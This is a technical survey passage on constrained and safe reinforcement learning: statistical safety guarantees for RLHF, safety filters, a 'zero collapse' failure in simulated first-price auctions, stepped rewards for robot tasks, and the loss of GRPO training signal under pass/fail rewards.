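Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical guarantee to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, follows the *Seldonian* framework, in which an algorithm may refuse to return a model. It first sets some prompts aside, then trains a candidate on the rest under a pessimistic limit:

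ĉ + Kŝ ≤ τ,

where ĉ and ŝ are the mean and standard deviation of the sampled costs and τ is the limit. The term Kŝ allows for sampling error and for the many times that training checks its own progress. With a batch of 64, 4,000 held-out prompts and a confidence level of 90%, their formula gives a K of about 0.69. If costs have a standard deviation of 5, the average cost must therefore be about 3.4 below the limit.

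The finished candidate then answers the m held-out prompts. The safety test computes an upper confidence bound on its average cost,

U = ĉ + t·ŝ/√m,

where t is the usual factor from Student's t-test, here about 1.28. If U is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model, and otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". With 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and a limit of 0, an average of −0.2 passes and an average of −0.05 fails. The printed algorithm compares the bound with 0 even when τ is not 0, so for other limits the test must first subtract τ from each cost.

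The theorem states that the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds τ is at most δ, here 10%. It assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is reasonable for 4,000 prompts. For bounded costs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a version without this assumption.

This theorem bounds average cost, not the share of harmful responses. The model with ninety answers at −1 and ten at +5 has a standard deviation of 1.8, so with 4,000 prompts its upper bound is about −0.36 and it passes easily. The 10% limit applies to all runs of the procedure, including those that return nothing. If training produced only unsafe candidates, up to 10% of them could pass, and every model returned would be unsafe. A developer who retrained and retested ten times on fresh prompts could have up to a 65% chance of accepting an unsafe model.

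Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B, and ran three kinds of test:

- **Failure rate.** In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, τ = 0 and 1,000 training prompts, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials didn't show whether the test would catch an unsafe one.
- **Stricter limits.** With LLaMA3.2-3B, they ran one trial for each τ of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met every limit, while Safe RLHF missed the last two.
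- **Quality.** GPT-4 compared LLaMA3.2-3B responses to 100 prompts. It preferred HC-RLHF to Safe RLHF for helpfulness by 55 to 30 and for harmlessness by 46 to 29, with the rest tied. The harmlessness result is borderline for a sample of this size.

### Certifiable Safe RLHF: a fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that multiplier methods meet the limit only on average over training iterations, as in the sine-wave example. They instead maximise

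E[r] − λ max(E[c] − d, 0)

with a fixed λ. In the earlier example, any λ above 1 now puts the optimum exactly at x = 0, because the penalty stops at the limit and no longer rewards going further below it.

By their theorem, if rewards are at most R_max in size and λ ≥ R_max/ε, the optimal policy exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit. The optimal policy must score at least as well as that policy once the penalty is included, so its penalty can't exceed the extra reward it earns. If rewards are between 0 and R_max, that extra reward is at most R_max, which gives the bound. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the extra reward can be twice as large, so λ must double.

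For R_max = 10 and ε = 0.01, λ has to be at least 1,000. In the example, the gradient would then be +1 just below the limit and −999 just above it, so with an ordinary step size, an update from just above the limit would move the policy far below it. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ in practice, so the theorem doesn't cover their training runs. The theorem also assumes that training finds the optimal policy, whereas HC-RLHF's test applies to any candidate.

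This penalty applies to the amount by which the average exceeds the limit, whereas RePO measures how far each case exceeds the limit and penalises the average of those amounts. For the ninety-and-ten model with a limit of 0, this penalty is zero and RePO's is 0.5λ. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces safety only in expectation.

### How many trials a guarantee needs

A designer who cares about the chance of violation can test it directly by counting violations. The test needs no gradient, so the indicator's jump does no harm. If the true probability of violation is p, then n independent trials contain no violations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300, this is 5% when

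p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099.

If 300 trials produce no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 1%. For n trials without a violation, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials, and one in a million takes about three million. HC-RLHF had 30 trials without a violation, which gives a bound of 9.5%, just below the promised 10%. Those trials also reused data through resampling, so they were not fully independent.

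### Classifier errors and new inputs

All these guarantees apply to the cost that a classifier or cost model assigns. If the classifier flags at most 1% of responses and catches 92% of harmful ones, at most about 1.1% of responses are harmful. But training may favour harmful responses that the classifier misses. If it catches only 10% of the harmful responses that remain, up to 10% of all responses could be harmful even though at most 1% are flagged.

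The cut-off may be in the wrong place. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the training loss unchanged, so the data don't determine which responses fall below the cut-off of 0. Safe RLHF adds safety labels to fix the zero point, but Pandit and colleagues show that the comparisons can outweigh these labels. Five responses have five labels but form ten pairs, and in Pandit and colleagues' example a safe response ends up on the unsafe side of the cut-off. They train on absolute labels instead, and their classifier agrees with human judgments about 92% of the time.

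The guarantees also assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Suppose a model violates the limit on half of all jailbreak prompts and on no others. If 1% of test prompts are jailbreaks, the violation rate is 0.5%. If attackers raise the share of jailbreaks to 20% in deployment, the rate rises to 10%, although the model hasn't changed.

### Run-time filters and safe sets

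A *safety filter* checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces any that would lead to failure. The filter has to account for more than the next step, because failure can become unavoidable before it happens. For example, a car speeding towards a wall one metre away will crash whatever the driver does. The filter therefore requires the *safe set*, the states from which the agent can avoid failure forever.

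*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) considers a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action could leave this set. If every episode starts inside the set, the agent never fails, during training or afterwards. The paper also proves that the best policy under the filter earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails. A guarantee of never failing is much stronger than a limit on average cost, but it assumes that a perfect filter exists. Building one usually requires a model of how the system responds to actions.

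Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, try to learn a safe set from pass/fail feedback. Let i(s) be 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise, and let b(s, a) be 1 if the agent can't avoid failure after taking action a. Then

b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) min b(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the minimum is over the actions a′ available there. An action is thus unsafe if the current state is a failure or if every action in the next state is unsafe.

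Unlike the smoothed Bellman equation, this one has no discount factor, so it can have several solutions. Castellano and colleagues prove that each solution marks a set in which the agent can stay safe forever, except for a spurious one that labels everything unsafe. Their algorithm trains on some states that the designer knows are safe, which helped avoid the spurious solution in their experiments. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics and an exact solution, whereas the trained network satisfies the equation only on the transitions in its training data.

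## Experiments in simulated auctions and control tasks

The calculations so far mostly concern a single parameter or exact gradients. In simulated tasks, researchers can train neural networks from finite batches and still know where the cut-off lies, so they can see what goes wrong near it. For example, a policy can reach the pass region, improve for many updates and then leave it.

### A repeated auction

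Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, study this failure in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each episode has five auctions against a rival that always bids 5. The learner gets one advertising impression for each win, and a campaign pays for the impressions at the end of the episode. In the example they analyse, each impression is worth 10, so a winning bid of *a* earns 10 − *a* and a losing bid earns nothing. An episode can earn at most 25.

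This payoff is the same as for the machine with a safety limit at 5, so the most profitable bids are right beside the cut-off. The policy draws each bid from a normal distribution, and a small neural network sets its mean and spread. In the main experiments, the mean starts at 10 and the spread at 0.5, so at first the learner wins every auction and breaks even. To make money, it has to cut its bid almost in half without going below 5.

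Each update uses 50 new episodes, or 250 bids. If the spread stays at 0.5, the position of the mean has these consequences:

| Mean bid | Auctions won | Average reward per episode | Batches without a single win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 | practically none |
| 5.85 (the best mean) | 96% | 19.6 | practically none |
| 5 | 50% | 11.5 | practically none |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.5 | 0.3% |
| 3.5 | 0.13% | 0.03 | 71% |
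| 3 | 0.003% | under 0.001 | 99% |

The best mean is only 0.85 above the cut-off, so a single update that lowers the policy's mean from there by 2 leaves it winning about one auction in 100, and a slightly larger drop leaves it winning almost none. Such updates can happen even at tiny learning rates, because the gradient comes from a random batch and the training loss sums the unscaled rewards of all 250 bids.

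If the learner loses all five auctions, it spends nothing and earns nothing, so under REINFORCE, the plain score-function estimator, the episode adds exactly zero to the update. A batch of such episodes leaves the policy unchanged. The update that pushed the policy below 5 came from a batch full of informative wins, but to recover, the policy needs wins that it now hardly ever samples. Kumar and colleagues call this *zero collapse*. It differs from the usual sparse-reward problem, in which a learner can't find a reward, because this learner had already found one.

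### Outcomes by learning rate

Kumar and colleagues trained each configuration with three random seeds. They count a run as collapsed if its average reward reached at least 5 in some epoch but was below 1 over the last 100 epochs. A collapse is early if the last epoch with a reward of 5 or more came in the first fifth of the run. With a fixed learning rate, 500 epochs and a ReLU output (which passes positive values on and turns negative ones into zero), they found:

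| Learning rate | REINFORCE | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | not tested | all three improve slowly, no collapse |
| 10⁻⁸ | not tested | all three collapse late |
| 10⁻⁷ | all three collapse early | all three collapse early |
| 10⁻⁶ | two collapse early, one stays low | not tested |
| 10⁻⁵ | none ever reaches a reward of 1 | not tested |

The REINFORCE outcomes were the same with and without a learned baseline. In the actor-critic method, the policy learns from a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. The actor-critic runs at 10⁻⁸ are the clearest examples of zero collapse, because the policy improved a great deal before its reward fell to almost nothing for the rest of training. The slow runs at 10⁻⁹ are hard to interpret, since they may have ended before the policy came close enough to the cut-off to cross it.

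### Smaller steps and smoother outputs

A bounded step size prevents one large gradient from throwing the policy across the cut-off. Kumar and colleagues set the learning rate anew at each update to

√(ε/(‖g‖² + 10⁻¹²)),

where g is the gradient. The parameters then move by at most √ε, however large the gradient is. The change in the *bids* can still vary, because the same movement in the parameters has a different effect in different parts of the network.

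The other main remedy replaces the ReLU output with *softplus*, log(1 + eᶻ), which looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. When the input z is negative, a ReLU's slope is exactly zero, and training can't adjust the bid through that unit. Softplus always has some slope, but the slope shrinks as the output does, so the same change in z changes a low bid less than a high one.

Each cell in the next table is a count of runs across three settings of the learning rate or ε. REINFORCE has 18 runs per row because half of them used a baseline.

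| Treatment | REINFORCE: final average of 5 or more | REINFORCE: collapsed | Actor-critic: final average of 5 or more | Actor-critic: collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU output, fixed rate | 0 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| ReLU output, bounded step | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Softplus output, fixed rate | 15 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Softplus output, bounded step | 17 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

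The rows aren't directly comparable, because the bounded-step runs lasted 1,000 epochs and the fixed-rate runs 500, and the two bounded-step rows used different values of ε. A final average of 5 is also a low threshold when 25 is possible, although the REINFORCE runs with both remedies and the two larger values of ε settled at around 20, close to the 19.6 in the first table.

Softplus may owe much of its success to a change of scale that raises the learning rate at which training fails. In longer runs with a softplus output, the actor-critic method did not collapse at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, collapsed late at 10⁻⁶ and collapsed early at 10⁻⁵. With a ReLU output, it showed the same pattern at rates 100 times lower. REINFORCE with softplus also failed in all six runs once the rate reached 10⁻⁴. A developer who switched to softplus without changing the learning rate would see the problem disappear,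 but it would return at a higher rate.

The starting point mattered at least as much as either remedy. With ordinary random initial weights and no adjustment to the first bids, 23 of 27 runs earned zero in every epoch. Of the other four, three broke down numerically and one collapsed early. A designer can avoid this with only a rough idea of a winning bid, such as the break-even price, and does not need to know where the cut-off is.

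The baseline had a smaller effect. With softplus and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, REINFORCE without a baseline repeatedly dropped out of the high-reward region and returned, and adding the baseline made these drops much rarer. A positive baseline gives every losing bid a negative weight, so losing bids affect the gradient while the batch still contains some wins. Once every bid in the batch loses, the weighted terms mostly cancel, and the gradient has no consistent direction.

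Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, did not remove the problem either. With softplus outputs and three learning rates, six of nine actor-critic runs collapsed under Adam, compared with one of 18 REINFORCE runs.

### A critic that ranked the bids backwards

To find out why the actor-critic method was so much more fragile, Kumar and colleagues repeated the run with the 10⁻⁸ learning rate and stopped it shortly before the original had collapsed. They took a state in which two auctions were left and the learner already held one impression, and varied the current bid. For each bid, they compared the critic's estimate with a reference value calculated from the auction rules and 50,000 sampled final bids.

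- A bid just below 5 loses. The reference value is about 10, which is the payment still to come for the impression in hand. The critic's estimate was about 0.
- A bid just above 5 wins. It costs 5 now and raises the later payment to 20, for a reference value of about 15. The critic's estimate was about −5.

The critic had learned that winning costs money but not that the campaign pays out at the end. It therefore rated a losing bid 5 points above a narrowly winning one, when the losing bid was actually 5 points worse.

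Such a critic is harmless at first, because among winning bids a lower one is better by the same amount that the critic predicts. If the critic was already this wrong earlier in the run, it would have moved the policy correctly from 10 down towards 5 and then past the cut-off, which would explain both the long improvement and the sudden collapse. A smaller step only makes the policy move in the same wrong direction more slowly. Both networks share one learning rate, so the critic also corrects its error more slowly.

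That explanation is convincing for one run. Kumar and colleagues did not examine the critics in the runs that collapsed despite a bounded step and softplus outputs, so those runs may have failed for another reason. The rerun also wasn't an exact replay of the original.

The study is small, with one environment, one rival that always bids the same amount, three seeds per configuration, and policy networks with four hidden layers of four units each. It also lacks an obvious control, the same auction with a chance of winning that changes gradually with the bid instead of jumping at a cut-off. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the trouble comes from the jump and how much from ReLU units that switch off and stay off. The improvement with softplus fits either explanation.

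### Stepped rewards for simulated robots

In the auction, the critic's values were wrong. Deterministic policy gradient methods follow the critic's slope, which can be wrong even when the values are right. To test whether their smoothed Bellman equation helps, Na and Lee modified DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a widely used method of this type. Their version, Soft DDPG, trains the critic on the values of randomly perturbed next actions and updates the policy by comparing the critic's values at 50 perturbed actions instead of using its slope.

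Na and Lee's smallest test is a one-state task that rewards only actions near 0.5. The Soft DDPG critic shows a clearer rise around the rewarded interval than the DDPG critic, but they give no scores for the policies.

The larger tests use standard simulated robots whose usual graded rewards Na and Lee replaced with steps. The four-legged Ant, for example, earns 50 points the first time it passes each of six distances, from 0.5 to 20 units, and loses 10 if it falls. The scores are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations:

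| Task | Stepped reward | DDPG | Soft DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 50 at each of six distances | 191 ± 60 | 272 ± 6 |
| HalfCheetah | five levels, by speed | 1,599 ± 350 | 1,698 ± 224 |
| Hopper | 5 for every 0.5 units forward | 14.9 ± 4.3 | 22.3 ± 9.3 |
| Walker2d | 2 for every 0.2 units forward | 12.5 ± 4.1 | 79.5 ± 46.7 |
| Humanoid | 3 for standing almost still, 20 for sustained running | 580 ± 321 | 144 ± 15 |
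| Inverted Pendulum | 10 per step when almost exactly upright | 10,275 ± 54 | 10,383 ± 3 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 1, 5 or 20 per step, by angle | 14,679 ± 4,693 | 19,284 ± 58 |

Soft DDPG has the higher average on six of the seven tasks. With only five runs each, chance could easily produce the differences on HalfCheetah and Hopper. The higher score on Hopper corresponds to only about 2 units of forward movement. On Inverted Pendulum, both methods score close to the maximum.

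Some of Soft DDPG's larger gains may have little to do with the stepped reward. It also beat DDPG with the ordinary graded reward, by 3,742 to 1,704 on Ant and by 9,343 to 280 on Inverted Double Pendulum. Na and Lee also used Ant to choose the amount of smoothing, which gives their method an advantage there. Walker2d is better evidence that the method helps with steps, because DDPG was ahead there with the graded reward, by 2,218 to 1,650, and fell far behind when the reward became stepped.

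On Humanoid, by contrast, Soft DDPG scored a quarter as much as DDPG. This may be because the Humanoid body has more joints to control than the others, and the noise in a score-function estimate grows with the number of action dimensions. Na and Lee do not test this explanation.

Results were similar on four further tasks. Soft DDPG averaged higher than DDPG on stepped versions of BipedalWalker, Pendulum and Mountain Car, and the two methods tied on LunarLander at about 99. The difference on Mountain Car may mean little. Soft DDPG averaged 19.4 and DDPG 15.1, but reaching the top of the hill is worth 100 on its own. Both averages are consistent with a car that rocks back and forth and collects the two smaller bonuses without reaching the top.

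Smoothing can greatly reduce performance when the reward doesn't need it. With graded rewards, DDPG had a higher average than Soft DDPG on five of the seven main tasks, including Humanoid by 2,496 to 438. On LunarLander, DDPG scored 273 and Soft DDPG scored −788. Smoothing everything is therefore risky for a designer who isn't sure that jumps in the reward are the problem. The comparison also leaves out TD3, a standard successor to DDPG that already adds noise to the next action when it trains the critic, so it is unclear how much of Soft DDPG's gain TD3 would have achieved.

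### Contact tasks and the mixture of estimators

When a robot touches objects, a tiny change in its actions can make the outcome jump, even if the reward is graded. For example, a slightly different throw can make a ball hit a wall instead of clearing it. A *differentiable simulator* can calculate exactly how the outcome of a simulated movement depends on each action, which the pathwise estimator needs, but this calculation ignores the jumps.

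Suh and colleagues compared the pathwise estimator, the score-function estimator and their own mixture of the two on five small tasks:

- **Ball with wall.** The goal is to throw a ball as far as possible past a wall. The pathwise estimator got stuck where the landscape is flat, and the other two found the best throw.
- **Momentum transfer.** A ball has to hit a bar on a pivot and spin it as fast as possible. The best hits are close to a miss. The pathwise estimator took no account of the drop and pushed the throw over the edge, where it couldn't recover. The other two settled on a slightly weaker hit at a safe distance from the edge.
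- **Pushing.** One block pushes another to a target over 200 time steps, with a simulated spring at the point of contact. The pathwise estimator did better with a soft spring (stiffness 10) and the score-function estimator with a stiff one (stiffness 1,000).
- **Friction.** One body drags another by friction. The pathwise estimator improved faster at first, but performance quickly got worse once the body on top slid off.
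- **Tennis.** A paddle whose controller has 21 parameters bounces balls to a target over 200 time steps. The pathwise estimator still missed many balls at the end of training, and the other two learned to return them.

In the first two tasks the estimators converged to different solutions, so more training time with the pathwise estimator would not have helped. The mixture did well on all five tasks, but on friction and tennis it was only slightly faster than the score-function estimator alone. A pathwise sample also takes more computation than a score-function sample, which could cancel a small speedup.

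Onoda and colleagues repeated these tests in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026). They confirmed that the pathwise estimator fails near jumps, and that weighting the two estimators by their measured variance fails as well. They also found the mixture hard to use, because the designer must set an error tolerance. The values that worked ranged from 0.005 for the ball and wall to 100 million for stiff pushing, with 1,000 for tennis and 30,000 for friction in between. With small batches the mixture often stopped using the pathwise estimator altogether, even in smooth regions where that estimator works best, because the mixture's safety check relies on the noisy score-function estimate.

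Their replacement, DDCG (discontinuity detection composite gradient), uses a different check. It asks whether the pathwise gradients can account for how much the results vary within a batch. It trusts the variance weights only if

v + e ≥ 2(1 − c)·Var(f)/σ² − 2‖ḡ‖²,

where v is the measured variance of the pathwise gradients, ḡ is their average, e is an allowance for sampling error, f is the result of each attempt, and c sets how strict the check is. If the check fails, DDCG uses only the score-function estimate.

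The running example illustrates the check with σ = 1 and c = 0.3, the value that Onoda and colleagues use throughout. For a smooth reward equal to the action, every pathwise gradient is 1 and the variance of the rewards is 1. The left side is 0 and the right side is 1.4 − 2 = −0.6, so the check passes. For a pass/fail reward with θ exactly at the cut-off, every pathwise gradient is 0 but the variance of the rewards is 0.25. The right side is now 0.35, so the check fails and DDCG correctly switches to the score-function estimate. If every attempt in a batch fails, both sides are 0 and the check passes, but neither estimator gives a useful gradient.

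With the same c on every task, DDCG matched or outperformed the hand-tuned mixture, and any value of c from 0.1 to 0.9 gave almost the same performance. It also worked with batches as small as 10. On stiff pushing, both the mixture and DDCG settled close to plain variance weighting. This suggests that the stiff spring made the gradients noisy, rather than biasing the pathwise estimator as Onoda and colleagues had expected.

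### Variance or bias in standard robotics tasks

Onoda and colleagues then tested whether jumps are the main obstacle in ordinary robotics benchmarks. They used CartPole, Ant and Hopper in a differentiable simulator, and raised the stiffness of ground contact to 10 times the standard value for Ant and 50 times for Hopper. Their method for these tasks, IVW-H, weights the two gradient estimates without looking for jumps. At each time step, and for each joint separately, it measures how much each estimate varies across parallel simulations and gives more weight to the one that varies less.

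On CartPole, every method except the pure score-function estimator reached a similar reward. On Ant, IVW-H did best, and neither the score-function nor the pathwise estimator did well alone. Suh and colleagues' mixture was no better than simple variance weighting there, even after tuning. On Hopper, the pure score-function estimator beat the pure pathwise one, and IVW-H again did best. GIPPO, an earlier method that also uses simulator gradients, failed to learn the Hopper task, although it trained reliably with the standard contact settings.

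Onoda and colleagues conclude that variance, rather than bias from jumps, is the main difficulty in these benchmarks. Their results support this, but the only jump-aware method in their robotics comparison was the mixture they had just shown to be hard to tune. The case would be much stronger if they had also tested DDCG there and it too had failed to improve on plain variance weighting.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they test different kinds of task. Suh and colleagues chose tasks in which the best behaviour lies beside a jump, so the pathwise estimator's bias determines where training ends up. The robotics benchmarks model contact with stiff springs and give graded rewards for movement, so most small changes in an action produce a small, useful change in the result. Neither paper gives a reason to use the pathwise estimator on a pass/fail reward.

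### Exploration noise and measured cliffs

The amount of random noise in the policy affects performance in all these tasks, and the best amount varies by task. When Na and Lee varied the smoothing scale on Ant from 0.001 to 0.5, performance collapsed at the smallest value, peaked at 0.2 and fell at 0.5.

Wang, Herbert and Gao found in 2024 that too much noise caused failures with a quadrotor, while too little left the landscape too rough to optimise for a simulated one-legged hopper. No single noise level is therefore safe for every task.

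In *Cliff Diving* (2022), Sullivan and colleagues looked directly for sharp drops in reward. They moved the parameters of policies for 27 common reinforcement-learning environments step by step in chosen directions and measured the average reward at each step. Many of the environments had cliffs along the direction of the policy gradient, where a small further step caused a large loss of reward. An older actor-critic method, A2C, often stepped off these cliffs. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which discourages large changes to the policy in one update, mostly avoided them.

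These cliffs are in the *average* reward, and many of them don't come from a thresholded evaluation. A walking robot that leans slightly too far forward falls over, whatever the reward function is. The PPO result is encouraging for the auction learner, because PPO limits how much the policy's behaviour changes, while the bounded step used by Kumar and colleagues limits only how much its parameters change. They name PPO as a method to test next.

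### From small simulations to larger systems

Errors are easier to trace to their causes in small simulations, where researchers can draw many samples. Kumar and colleagues could compare the critic's estimates with 50,000 sampled outcomes, and Onoda and colleagues used up to a million samples to estimate the true gradient for their simplest test functions. A developer training a large language model can rarely draw that many samples for even one prompt, and so could miss an error like the backwards ranking of bids.

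The failure rates generalize much less well. Six of nine runs collapsed, but those runs used a tiny network and three particular learning rates. Larger networks, bigger batches and standard safeguards could make this failure rarer, while longer training could give it more chances to occur.

Some of the causes also depend on the training method. The dispute over differentiable simulators has little direct relevance to language models, because the basic pathwise estimator can't handle discrete tokens. GRPO has no critic, so a critic's mistaken ranking can't affect it. But it still needs some answers to pass, and a batch in which every answer fails provides as little training signal for GRPO as for the auction learner.

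Language-model training often includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which the auction learner lacked. This penalty can help a policy recover because it produces a gradient even when every reward in the batch is zero. In the auction, it would have pulled a mean bid of 3 back across the cut-off, towards the starting value of 10. The penalty helps only if the starting model passes some of the time; otherwise, it pulls the policy back to a different part of the same plateau.

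## Experiments with language models: loss of training signal under pass/fail rewards

Developers often train language models on mathematics, code and tool use by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each answer and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. GRPO compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. If the answers all pass or all fail, their rewards are equal and the prompt gives no reward signal. Generating this *uniform group* takes as much compute as generating a group with both passes and failures.

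### One GRPO update

Take a mathematics problem whose correct answer is 19. One round of GRPO works like this:

1. The current model writes a group of G answers, here eight.
2. The checker compares each final answer with 19. Suppose two pass.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each pass therefore gets an *advantage* of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.
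4. Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage. The optimiser makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set factor, often 20%, in one round.
5. The optimiser averages over all prompts in the batch and, in the original version of GRPO, subtracts the KL penalty.

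The advantages depend only on the number of passes:

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Rewards of 1 and −1 would give the same table, because the normalisation cancels any change of scale.

All failures in a group get the same advantage, as Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SEAL*. An answer that reaches 18 because of one error in the last line gets the same −0.58 as gibberish. Its correct steps also get that advantage, so the update makes them less likely along with the error, unless passing answers contain the same steps and offset the effect.

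### How the signal depends on the pass rate

Let p be the model's pass rate on a prompt, and let S be the gradient of the log-probability of a whole answer. In a very large group, a pass has the advantage √((1 − p)/p) given earlier, and a failure has −√(p/(1 − p)). Multiplying these by the shares of passes and failures gives √(p(1 − p)) and −√(p(1 − p)). The average update is therefore

√(p(1 − p)) · (E[S | pass] − E[S | fail]).

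Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) derive this in *Goldilocks RL*. The factor in front is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1. The difference in brackets varies from prompt to prompt, so the factor alone doesn't determine the size of the update. But if the gradient for a single token never exceeds B and an answer has at most T tokens, the update can't exceed 2BT√(p(1 − p)).

Without the division by the standard deviation, the factor would be p(1 − p). At a pass rate of 1%, the division raises it from 0.0099 to 0.0995, so GRPO gives hard prompts much more weight than plain reward maximisation does.

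Small groups lose most of that extra weight. In a group of eight with k passes, the factor is √(k/8 · (1 − k/8)), which is zero for a uniform group. The probability of a uniform group is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For several pass rates this gives:

| Pass rate | Factor, very large group | Average factor, groups of 8 | Uniform groups of 8 | Uniform groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
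| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.026 | 92% | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.0026 | 99.2% | 98.4% |

When passes are rare, the average factor in groups of eight is about 2.6p, where p is the pass rate. If the pass rate falls tenfold, the signal therefore also falls tenfold, rather than roughly threefold as the square root would give. Increasing the group size helps only slowly. At a pass rate of 1%, a group needs 69 answers for an even chance of containing a pass.

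The table is symmetric, so a prompt that the model solves 99% of the time also produces uniform groups 92% of the time. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of prompts with only correct answers kept rising during training. As a result, fewer prompts in each batch contributed to the gradient, which can make it noisier.

### The pass rate over many rounds

Mroueh derives how the pass rate on one prompt changes from round to round. Let q be the starting model's pass rate, pₙ the pass rate after round n, and β the strength of the KL penalty. Then

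pₙ/(1 − pₙ) = q/(1 − q) · exp(1/(β sₙ₋₁)), with sₙ₋₁ = √(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁) + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each round multiplies the *starting* odds of passing by a factor that depends on how much the rewards varied in the round before.

The pass rate can overshoot. With q = 1% and β = 5, it goes to 7.0%, then 2.2%, 3.8% and 2.8%, and settles near 3.1%. When passes are rare, the rewards vary little, so the normalisation gives each pass a large weight and the pass rate jumps. The rewards then vary more, each pass gets less weight, and the KL penalty pulls the model back. With q = 0.1% and the same β, the pass rate goes to 36%, then 0.15%, 15% and 0.18%, and never settles.

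Mroueh proves that the pass rate converges to a value above q, but only if it starts close enough to that value and β is large enough to damp the oscillation. The recursion also assumes that there is no clipping, that each round finds the exact optimum among all possible policies, and that q is above zero. If q is zero, the pass rate stays at zero. A further theorem shows that if the optimisation errors over all rounds add up to δ, the final pass rate is within 2δ of the predicted one.

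Mroueh trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with groups of 16 and β = 0.1. The average pass rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. In a small sample of questions, the pass rate rose quickly to 100% on some and oscillated on others. It hardly changed on questions that the starting model never solved.

These patterns fit the theory, but the measured pass rates are lower than it predicts. With β = 0.1 the exponent is at least 20, so the recursion predicts a pass rate above 99% even for a question that the starting model solves once in a million attempts. Some of the gap may arise because the recursion describes training prompts, while these were test questions. Mroueh attributes the remaining error to computation and sampling. The recursion is more useful for explaining the oscillations than for forecasting final pass rates.

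### Resampling until the batch is full

The simplest remedy is to discard uniform groups and sample more prompts until the batch contains only mixed groups. Yu and colleagues call this *dynamic sampling*. It matters especially in their system because they also drop the KL penalty, so a uniform group gives no gradient from the pass/fail reward.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it on 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Each batch had 512 prompts with 16 answers each. The test was AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, and the scores are averages over 32 attempts. Plain GRPO reached 30%. Four other changes, including a length penalty, raised the score to 42%, and resampling then raised it to 50%.

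The eight-point gain from resampling is the largest single gain in that sequence, but resampling was added last, so the gain is weak evidence of what it would do on its own. Yu and colleagues also warn that small changes in the set-up can lead to very different results, which is a reason for caution about any one comparison of this kind.

One of the four other changes lets a rare answer become more likely faster once the model has found it. The usual 20% clipping limit allows a token with a probability of 0.01 to rise only to about 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit. Yu and colleagues raise the upper limit to 28%, which reduces the minimum number of rounds the rare token needs to reach a probability of one half from 22 to 16.

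Resampling requires generating more answers. At a pass rate of 1%, getting a group of 16 that contains both passes and failures takes 6.7 attempts on average, or about 108 answers. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) cautions that the method requires extra computation for this reason. Yu and colleagues nevertheless report little change in total training time, because the longest answers largely determined how long each round took and training needed fewer rounds.

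Resampling discards groups with no passing answer, so even a full batch contains nothing from prompts that the model never solves. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps the resampling and amplifies advantages according to a prompt's difficulty, but this can't help a prompt with no passing answer, since its advantages are all zero.

### Choosing prompts before the model answers

Resampling detects a uniform group only after the model has written the answers. Mahrooghi and colleagues try to predict uniformity from the question. A smaller model, the *selector*, estimates the standard deviation of the rewards a question would produce. For each training prompt, the method draws eight candidate questions at random and takes the one with the highest estimate, but one time in five it picks at random. The selector continues to train on the results, so its choices can change as the main model improves.

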